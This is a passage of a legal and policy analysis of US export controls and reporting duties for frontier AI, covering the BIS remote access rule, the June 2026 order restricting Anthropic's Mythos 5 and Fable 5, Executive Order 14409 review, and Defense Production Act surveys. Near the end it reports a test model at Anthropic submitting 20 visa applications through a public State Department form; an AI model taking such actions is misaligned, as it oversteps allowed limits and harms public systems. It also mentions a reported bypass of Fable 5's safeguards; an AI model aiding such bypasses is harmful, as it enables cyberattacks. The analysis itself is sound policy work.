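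A direct challenge would face the same obstacles as a challenge to an "is informed" notice. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court described a claim that an agency has acted wholly outside its powers as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a last attempt with little chance of success. Suppliers and operators also need BIS's goodwill for their other licences. A challenge is therefore more likely to come from a company that BIS tries to fine, which could argue in its defence that the rule is invalid.

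The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's advisers on security policy. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The law firm WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. The outside authorship probably does not make the rule invalid, since BIS issued it under its own name and the president may direct how agencies use their powers. But it might matter in practice if BIS's staff interpret the rule narrowly or a later administration wants a reason to revise it.

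### Comments, corrections and lawsuits

BIS made the rule effective immediately and asked for comments afterwards. The 60-day comment period ends on 18 January 2027, a federal holiday, so most firms give 19 January as the deadline. BIS may then revise the rule, but companies must comply in the meantime. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as the main subjects for comment. The 90-day deadline for existing services comes four weeks after the comment period closes, so operators cannot count on changes before then.

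It is unclear whether anyone had sued over the rule by early December 2026. The law firms' alerts, including one of the latest, published by Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney on 3 December, focus on compliance. They mention no correction from BIS that resolves the conflict over recommender systems.

### Training runs outside the rule

Section 744.24 puts no duty on an American or allied developer that trains its own model abroad. If a French developer rents 100,000 GB300s in India and trains a model using 10^27 operations for European customers, neither it nor the operator needs a licence under the section, as long as the site does not also serve restricted companies above the threshold. The French developer does not have to tell BIS about the run, test the model for dangerous abilities or protect its weights.

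The licence requirement in the Chinese cases depends on the customer and the amount of computing power, so BIS does not have to consider the model there either. Training a harmless translation model requires the same licence as training a model that can find security flaws, if the developer rents the same chips. BIS decides each application individually and could ask about the model then, but it has not published a test for what kinds of training it would allow.

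A Chinese developer also has several ways to keep training without a licence under § 744.24. It can stay below the threshold at each of several unrelated sites, rent computing power in the United States, or use hardware that is not subject to the EAR. It might also find an operator willing to break the rule. BIS cannot see chips being rented in a foreign data centre, so it would have to learn of the violation from the operator's records, a supplier's report or an informant.

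Data centres that US companies operate abroad may yet face a different kind of restriction. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that President Trump recently commented on limiting them, but it is unclear whether this will become policy.

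## Federal orders and reviews aimed at particular models

Under the remote access rule, BIS decides who may train on American chips abroad without considering the resulting model. Five months before the rule, in June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted particular models instead. It ordered Anthropic, a Californian AI developer, to keep two finished models away from foreigners everywhere, and withdrew the order 18 days later. This is the first known case of officials using export law to cut off access to a named model, so it is the best guide to what they might try with a model trained abroad.

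### The order to Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and it held the model back from wide release. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 and a version for the general public, Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, in Dawn, 2026).

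On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before the company sent either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee, and any company not organised under US law. The order therefore applied to a customer in London, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign engineers in San Francisco. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

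Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to approved organisations, including their foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The approved organisations were American and run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

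The withdrawal came with conditions. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, another Reuters report, published by techpartner.news, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

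### What each side argued

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) relays in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the bypass. He said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He also said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work.

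Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. He also said assessments were the responsibility of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic added that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so recalling a model for every narrow bypass would stop all new releases. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to define that power and its procedure.

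The two accounts differ mainly on whether the bypass gave a hacker anything that other models did not already offer. Outsiders cannot settle this because neither side has published the demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Their support is some evidence that the flaws were minor, but they probably had not seen the government's evidence.

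Some observers suspected that the June order against Anthropic was retaliation. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Later in June, the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back a comparable model, which makes retaliation less likely to be the whole explanation. But that request doesn't explain why only Anthropic received a binding order.

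### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for it:

- **§ 744.22(b) of the EAR** allows BIS to require a licence for specific transactions when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence organisations in China, Russia and a few other countries.
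- **Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code**, part of ECRA, allows the Commerce Department to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

The order was far broader than § 744.22. The government's best reply is that the section covers the risk of diversion, and a Chinese military unit can open an account through a company in almost any country, but that argument would justify a worldwide licence requirement for nearly any online product. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record supports a concern about military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a requirement that covers every foreign person. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that such letters usually concern named customers or activities, often chip sales to particular Chinese companies.

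The ECRA ground has a procedural weakness. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Congress attached it to technologies that agencies have identified together, after public notice and comment. Kessler told the House committee that the letter had gone through no interagency review and needed none. He compared it with ordinary licence decisions, which the State, Defense and Energy departments also review. That comparison is fair for § 744.22, but it does not explain how the department could skip the steps in section 4817. Four House members, two from each party, asked about this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

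Lutnick did not rely on ECCN 4E091, the 2025 control on model weights. The control was still in the regulations but unenforced. Some commentators assumed that it no longer existed, including Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which dates its rescission to May 2025. Using the control would have meant reviving part of a rule that the administration had condemned. It would also have achieved little, because it did not restrict API access or most foreign employees of American companies.

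### Deemed exports

The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed export rule. Under § 734.13 of the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If an American chip company shows controlled design files to an Indian engineer in Texas, it has exported them to India. The same release outside the United States is a deemed reexport.

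The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write, and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. It does not cover object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. A foreign employee in California may therefore use a controlled program without a deemed export, as long as she has no access to its source code or the technology behind it.

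Model weights are not clearly either technology or object code under the export rules. BIS treated them as technology when it created 4E091, and under that classification, giving a French engineer in San Francisco a copy of the weights is an export to France. But people cannot read weights any better than object code. If a court classed them as object code, the government could not use the deemed export rule to keep them from foreign staff in the United States, although sending the file abroad would still be an export.

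### Is using a model an export?

Most of Anthropic's customers use its models through a service and never receive the weights. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have been trying to control:

| Controlled item | What reaches the customer | Difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing, because they stay on the developer's servers | The control affects only staff who handle the weights |
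| Answers | Text or code, some of which might help to build a controlled item | Most answers are harmless, and Lutnick named no controlled item that they would help to build |
| Access | The ability to use the running model | BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export |

There is some logic to treating a model's answers as the export. If Fable 5 wrote attack code for a customer abroad, the code might count as controlled technology, and the customer would have received it. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, before anyone had asked for such an answer. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS has said that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

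The government's strongest argument for controlling access is that distillation lets a rival copy much of a model's ability without seeing the weights. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay responds by comparing distillation to working out a program's source code from its object code. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet BIS does not treat giving foreigners object code in the United States as a release of the source code. The comparison is good, though distillation may be more practical at scale than rebuilding a large program by hand.

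According to Mayer Brown, BIS had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled item. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from at least 1996 and plainly refers to something else.

The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that its members also thought existing controls did not cover remote access. Current law therefore gives the June order weak support as applied to ordinary customers and rather better support as applied to staff who could copy the weights.

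On 23 June Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued over the controls in the federal court in Washington. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority, and that Fable's answers were informational materials that the government may not restrict under sanctions law. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court nothing to order. Legion could reply that he had reserved the right to reimpose them, since courts sometimes hear a case when the government is free to repeat what it did. No ruling on the merits appears to be public.

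### A model trained abroad

An order under § 744.22(b) works only if the model is subject to the EAR, which is doubtful for weights that have never left a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

BIS could argue that weights trained by American engineers with American code are of US origin wherever the chips are. The EAR do not specify what determines the origin of weights. BIS wrote § 734.9(l), the 2025 rule on weights made abroad, which suggests that it did not expect origin alone to be enough. Until November 2026, Lutnick could have invoked that section for a large closed model that an American developer trained in Abu Dhabi, if he had been willing to abandon the promise not to enforce it.

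The control on US persons, § 744.6, could bind the company even if its weights are outside the EAR. BIS could send it a notice about customers linked to Chinese or Russian military intelligence, but would struggle to justify one about users in France. Even so, a developer that could not tell which users the notice covered might shut the model down for everyone, as Anthropic did.

An order like the June one could also interrupt a training run, although Lutnick restricted access only to finished models. If an American company were training a model in Abu Dhabi with Indian and Emirati engineers on site, an order barring every foreign person would cut those engineers off from the model, provided its weights were subject to the EAR. The company would have to replace them with Americans or stop training. At Anthropic, the restriction on foreign staff lasted two weeks.

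A subsidiary organised under Emirati law is a foreign person, even if Americans own all of it. An order like the one in June would stop the parent from sending it the model. If the subsidiary trained the model itself, the weights would probably be outside the EAR, and § 744.6 would bind only its American employees. But a notice to the parent could still bar it from supporting the subsidiary's work on the listed military-intelligence uses, and few subsidiaries could train a frontier model without their parent's code and staff.

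The Commerce Department could not send a French company an effective order of this kind about weights held in Paris or Abu Dhabi, even if the company had trained them on Nvidia chips. Officials would have to act on the chips, through a notice to the supplier or operator, or add the developer to the Entity List. BIS had not added anyone to that list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that S&P Global cites.

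A foreign developer can bring a copy of its model under US jurisdiction by storing it in the United States, for example to give American customers faster answers, but the original stays outside US jurisdiction if it is kept abroad.

To keep a foreign model off the American market, the government would need legal authority over imports. Executive Order 13873 of 2019 allows the Commerce Department to block technology transactions involving foreign adversaries, and BIS used it in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. BIS could also ban a Chinese AI service, but the order would be much harder to apply to a French or Emirati developer with no ties to a foreign adversary. Such a ban would cut the developer off from American customers but would not stop it from training the model.

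### Review before release under Executive Order 14409

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary, two-part process for developers to show new models to the government. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design it, in consultation with the White House, the Commerce Department's standards institute and others.

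The agencies were to build a classified set of tests for a model's hacking abilities. The NSA's director uses these tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The definition sets no fixed amount of training computation, unlike earlier rules, which used 10^26 operations.

A developer may then take the following steps, according to the text published by the White House:

1. Ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to be covered.
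2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. Choose with the government which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive early access.

Under the order, the 30-day window comes before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait considerably longer than 30 days. News reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release.

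The order does not address where a developer trains a model or the developer's nationality. A model trained in Abu Dhabi could therefore be a covered frontier model on the same terms as one trained in Texas, and a French developer could in principle volunteer. Developers can approach the government during development, so officials might learn of an offshore run before it ends. But they would hear only from developers that volunteered, and the order creates no duty to report a run's location or size.

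The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay away or if 30 days is too short to find a problem. It also notes the security risk of storing sensitive details about many models in federal computer systems, which would attract hackers. For companies, joining could mean closer cooperation on security but also harder questions about their training data and model design. Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that a developer can do little to contest a finding that its model is covered, because the evidence is classified and the order contains no standard for the decision.

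### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and whether review is voluntary

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed his order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, though it had planned an open launch. OpenAI said it had shown the model to the government beforehand and was limiting the release at the government's request. According to CNA, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

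The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI had just watched the Commerce Department force a competitor's product off the market, so it had a strong incentive to agree to a request. Kessler's testimony supports this argument. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

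The think tank also sees a contradiction between the order to Anthropic and section 3(c) of the executive order, which provides that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing of new models. The contradiction is more political than legal, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Lutnick claimed to be using one of those powers.

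OpenAI faced real pressure, but not a licence requirement. Launching on 26 June would have broken no law, and OpenAI would have had a plausible legal argument against a letter like Anthropic's. It may have preferred a wait of less than two weeks to a dispute. A developer abroad would have less to fear from refusing, unless it relied on American chips or needed to store its weights in the United States.

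### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what it left unclear.

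Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the government to publish the framework. Open-source developers were largely left out of the industry preview. A large company that has read the rules can plan its release around them, while a small or foreign one may not know that they apply to it. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, writes that the 132 pages the government released in September revealed very little.

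Critics also fear favouritism. With no public standard, officials could delay one company's model and approve its rival's, or decide which organisations get early access for political reasons, and outsiders could not tell. There is no public evidence that this has happened under the framework.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. Publishing them would show hostile governments which attacks American agencies consider most dangerous, and developers could train models to do well on the known questions. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*, an article critical of the framework, also says that some technical detail should stay classified. It suggests keeping the tests secret but publishing a simple measure of computation or ability, so that developers know whether the government is likely to review their models. The security argument does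 not explain why the list of participants, the timetable or the procedure for disputing a decision must also be secret.

Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. The UAE, for example, might want to test a model trained in Abu Dhabi before anyone uses it. An American developer that had promised the NSA confidentiality might have to refuse, even though it was using the UAE's land and electricity.

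## Duties to report training runs

As of early December 2026, no federal rule appeared to require developers to report training runs, in the US or abroad, although the legal power the government had used to require reports in 2024 still existed. In January 2024, the government used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law for mobilising American industry, to order companies to report on their largest training runs. BIS then proposed a permanent reporting rule that would have covered American companies' runs abroad. Developers who show their models to the government under Executive Order 14409 do so voluntarily.

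### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena or other means if he considers it necessary or appropriate for carrying out the Act (U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*). He can require reports, inspect premises and records, and take sworn testimony. In 2003, Congress added that the power covers studies of how well US industry can support the national defence.

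Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS, which is why an export control agency also surveys American manufacturers. In November 2026, for example, Newsroom America reported that the Pentagon and BIS would survey about 500 organisations on obstacles to 3D printing in the defence industry.

Section 705 has several limits and penalties:

- Before an inquiry begins, officials must define its scope and purpose and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data.
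- The government must keep answers confidential if the company asks, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence.
- Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.
- A federal court can order a person to obey a subpoena and punish further refusal as contempt.

The fine is a hundredth of the maximum criminal fine under ECRA and is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips. The threat of prison or contempt is more likely to persuade a company to answer.

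Congress did not limit "any person" to Americans. A court can enforce a subpoena against anyone who lives, is found or does business in its district, so BIS could plausibly demand information from a French developer with a New York office. The developer could reply that courts presume a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and that training a model in Abu Dhabi has little to do with American industry. BIS would have a much easier case against an American company, because US courts can generally order a company to produce records it controls abroad.

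### Executive Order 14110 and the January 2024 survey

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to use the DPA to collect two kinds of information.

First, companies had to report if they were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Second, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

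The order set temporary thresholds until the department wrote its own. A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if its developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

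On 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning frontier AI models. The answers are confidential. The survey showed the government the state of the industry at only one point in time, and BIS wanted regular updates.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS proposed a new section of its survey regulations, § 702.7, on 11 September 2024. The text is in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Reporting would have worked as follows:

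1. **Trigger.** A "covered U.S. person" had to report if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, one of two activities. One was any training run of more than 10^26 operations. The other was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with connections faster than 300 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second.
2. **Notice.** The company had to email BIS by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, listing activities it planned for the next six months as well as current ones.
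3. **Questions.** BIS would send questions, and the company had 30 days to answer.
4. **Corrections.** The company had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to answer a follow-up question, though it could ask for more time on the latter.
5. **Later quarters.** A company with nothing new to report had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop.

BIS would have asked about the company's training activities, how it protected training against attack, who owned and held the weights, and how it secured them. The company also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. BIS could also ask about other safety and national security risks.

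Suppose that in early April an American company planned to start a 10^26 run in Abu Dhabi on 1 September. Its 15 April notice would have had to include the run, giving BIS more than four months' warning. If the company had instead decided in late April to start on 1 June, its next notice would not have been due until 15 July, and with 35,000 GB300s it could have finished the run by then.

The proposal would have required companies to inform BIS but not to get its permission, so BIS could not have used it to stop either run. A company that refused to report would have faced the penalties in section 705, because the proposal had none of its own.

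### What the thresholds covered

An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The cluster threshold therefore works out as:

10^20 ÷ (9.895 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s

But BIS did not specify the precision of the operations. An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so counting 8-bit operations would lower the threshold to about 50,500 chips. The 70,000 H100s that an American cloud company could have installed in Abu Dhabi in the earlier example would exceed the threshold only if 8-bit operations were counted.

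A cluster at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or in about 39 days at 30% of peak. A smaller cluster could still produce a frontier model over a longer period, so the threshold for training runs mattered more. A developer with 43,000 H100s would have had no cluster to report, but would have had to report a 90-day run of 10^26 operations.

BIS raised the minimum network speed in the order's definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, which excluded many ordinary data centres. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre, so an operator could not have avoided reporting by spreading closely connected machines over several buildings. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models.

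When BIS published the proposal, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It also noted that the training-run threshold was higher than the computing power used to train all or virtually all existing models.

### American companies abroad

BIS's definition of a covered US person closely resembled the one in § 744.6, which controls what US persons may support, and expressly included the foreign branches of American companies. The duty therefore depended on who conducted the training run, not on where the computers were. The order specifically required companies to report the location of clusters.

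An American company that trained a model at its own branch in Abu Dhabi would have had to report on the same terms as if it had trained the model in Texas. It would have had to tell BIS about the training run, how it protected the weights and the results of safety tests, even if its chips needed no export licence.

BIS did not mention foreign subsidiaries, so a subsidiary formed under Emirati law would generally have been outside the definition. The American parent might still have had to report if its own engineers designed and ran the training, because it could then be "conducting" the run. But BIS did not explain how to divide responsibility between parent and subsidiary. A company that wanted to avoid reporting would have had a reason to put the project, its staff and its chips in a separate foreign company.

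The definition also included individual Americans. Read literally, it could have required an American who led a training run at a French laboratory to email BIS every quarter. BIS probably did not expect this, since it counted only companies when it estimated how many parties would have to report.

### Foreign companies using American chips

The reporting duty in § 702.7, unlike the chip controls, depended on the developer's nationality. An Emirati company that trained a model on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi would therefore not have had to report to BIS, however large the run.

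The limit suited the statute, since BIS argued that it needed the information to judge whether American industry could supply the military, and a foreign company's model is only indirectly relevant to that question.

BIS might have learned more about foreign runs by questioning American suppliers. Nvidia knows its direct customers, and American cloud companies know who rents their chips. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, proposed a chip registry to track large concentrations of computing power (Chaudhry 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*). A registry could have helped BIS locate a foreign cluster, but not learn what its owner was training.

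### Objections to mandatory reporting

Critics argued that Congress passed the DPA to secure military supplies, and that President Biden was using it to regulate AI safety without new legislation. BIS replied in the proposal that defence companies already use AI in aircraft, intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software. It said the government therefore needs to know which American companies can produce advanced models, whether the models work reliably and whether an enemy could disable them.

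This reply is convincing for questions about training plans, clusters and security, but less so for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. BIS argued that the government might have to invest in defences against such misuse, but that reasoning could justify an industrial survey of almost any dangerous technology. BIS's press release also emphasised safety, describing the reports as a way to ensure that AI met high standards of safety and reliability.

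The text of section 705 gives BIS a fairly strong case for requiring reports. Congress expressly allowed industry studies and reports, let the president decide whether information is needed, and did not limit how often he could ask for it. A court would probably accept a single survey more readily than a permanent reporting system for one industry, but the statute does not clearly separate the two.

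Grabow (2026) raises a broader concern about the DPA in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. He criticises presidents of both parties for stretching the meaning of national defence. His main target is subsidies for favoured industries, which cost taxpayers far more than reporting questionnaires.

BIS estimated that all companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year answering its questions. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Even ten times that much labor would cost little compared with the $7 billion of hardware in Colossus. The risk of a leak is more serious. A government database of every leading developer's training plans and security measures would attract foreign spies, and BIS itself asked for advice on how to store it.

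A company could also have argued that the government was compelling it to speak. A week before BIS published its proposal, a federal appeals court held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that California probably could not force social media companies to report publicly on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. An AI developer might object in the same way to describing its model as dangerous. But the comparison is weak, because BIS wanted mostly factual information and would have kept it confidential, much as it does with other industrial surveys.

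### What happened after January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his new policy.

The comment period on § 702.7 ended on 11 October 2024, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed the proposed rule as unfinished that November. BIS does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn it since, so the proposal is best described as dormant, and no company has to comply with it.

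The revocation of President Biden's order removed the president's instruction to collect the reports but did not change section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA). BIS had also relied on Executive Order 13603 of 2012, which generally delegates DPA powers. If that delegation remains in place, a later administration could send AI companies another survey without a new regulation. BIS sent the first one less than three months after Biden signed his order. A permanent quarterly duty would take longer, and BIS would probably need to ask for comments again because the thresholds and the industry have changed since 2024.

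### Whether section 705 is still in force

Congress gives most of the DPA an expiry date and has to keep extending it. The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* exempts a few sections from expiry, but section 705 is not one of them. Its recent history is:

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| October to November 2025 | Lapsed |
| From November 2025 | Extended to 30 January 2026 |
| From December 2025 | Extended to 30 September 2026 |
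| From September 2026 | Extended to 11 December 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) describes the November extension of the Act. The latest extension is in a stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

In early December 2026, section 705 was therefore still in force but due to expire within days. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), a law firm's account of the budget talks, reports that the White House was preparing for another stopgap law to 31 March 2027. Congress could extend the DPA in the same law, as it did in September, but it did not act in time to prevent the 2025 lapse.

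It is unclear whether section 705 would survive if the Act expired. Congress gave the president this power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but the general expiry clause ends section 705 along with most of the Act. The government could argue that the specific two-year extension should prevail over the general clause, because otherwise the extension would have no effect. Even if a court agreed, the president could still demand only information needed to administer or enforce the Act. After expiry, that might cover old contracts and loans, but it would be a poor basis for a new survey of AI companies.

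The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill, H.R. 7688, that would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031. The bill would raise to $100,000 the maximum fine for refusing to provide information, and would stop the president from using section 705 to collect sensitive personal information. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but no companion bill had reached the Senate by August. The bill would preserve the power to ask American companies about training abroad, but none of the changes the Congressional Research Service describes would require regular reports on that training.

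### The January 2024 proposal on cloud customers

On 29 January 2024, three days after BIS sent its survey, the Commerce Department proposed a different way to learn about foreign developers. The proposal would have required American companies that rent out computing power to identify their foreign customers and report any large AI training runs by those customers.

The proposal rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the law behind most US sanctions. President Trump had ordered the customer checks in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using rented American servers to hide. President Biden added the requirement to report AI training in Executive Order 14110.

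The proposal had three main parts:

- **Identity checks.** A provider had to verify who its foreign customers were, including the people who ultimately owned the account, and certify its procedures to the department each year.
- **Training reports.** A provider had to tell the department when it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in training a large model that might assist malicious cyber activity. Under the order's temporary test, this meant more than 10^26 operations on a large cluster.
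- **Restrictions.** The department could order providers to limit or end service to particular foreign customers, or to customers in particular countries.

The proposal also covered foreign resellers, because a provider might otherwise have avoided the checks by selling through a foreign company. The American provider had to make sure that each reseller checked its own customers, and had to give the department the reseller's written procedures on request. If a reseller learned of a large training run, it had to tell the provider, which then had to report it. If a provider found that a reseller was not complying, it had to get the problem fixed or end the relationship. The department could thus get information from a foreign company without regulating it directly, because the reseller depended on its American supplier.

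The proposal applied to computing products that an American company owned, even when it ran them abroad. An American cloud company's branch in Abu Dhabi would therefore have had to report an Emirati customer's frontier training run. If the company had a separately incorporated Emirati subsidiary, that subsidiary would generally not have been a US provider, but it could have counted as a foreign reseller if it sold the parent's service.

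The two 2024 proposals would have complemented each other. For a run above both thresholds, they would have worked roughly as follows:

| Who trains, and where | September 2024 proposal on developers | January 2024 proposal on cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| American company at its own branch in Abu Dhabi | Developer reports the run | No report |
| American company's Emirati subsidiary, on its own chips | Probably no report | No report |
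| Emirati company renting from an American cloud company in Abu Dhabi | Cloud company may have to report the cluster | Cloud company reports the run |
| Emirati company renting from a foreign reseller of that cloud company | Cloud company may have to report the cluster | Reseller informs the cloud company, which reports the run |
| Emirati company using Nvidia chips it owns | No report | No report |

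The proposals would have left a large gap, because a foreign developer could have trained on American chips without reporting if its cloud provider was also foreign.

Cloud companies objected that checking the identity of every foreign customer would be costly, and that some customers might move to foreign competitors that did not ask for documents. Providers would also have struggled to tell which customers were training models, though only a few customers rent enough chips for a frontier run. The department could have limited the identity checks to large accounts, but the hackers who prompted the 2021 order usually need only a few servers.

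The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn the cloud proposal. Revoking Executive Order 14110 removed the basis for the training reports, while the 2021 order on customer checks appears to have survived. The customer checks in the remote access rule do not replace the training reports, because an operator does not have to tell BIS about a training run by an Emirati or French customer.

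### The October 2026 demand for incident reports

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, the group agreed to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

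The task force then took a firmer position, stating that AI companies have a national security duty to report incidents involving their models and fix the damage, and that doing so is not voluntary, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios story. The news followed an incident in which a test model at Anthropic submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, 19 of them in August. Officials processed none of them.

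UA.News found no account of how the government would check compliance or punish a company that did not report. No specific legal basis appears to be public either. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that on 17 October Clayton cited the visa incident as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting. His remarks suggest that a binding duty did not yet exist.

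Several existing powers could support part of the demand:

- BIS could use section 705 to survey AI companies about incidents while the DPA remains in force. It does not appear to have done so.
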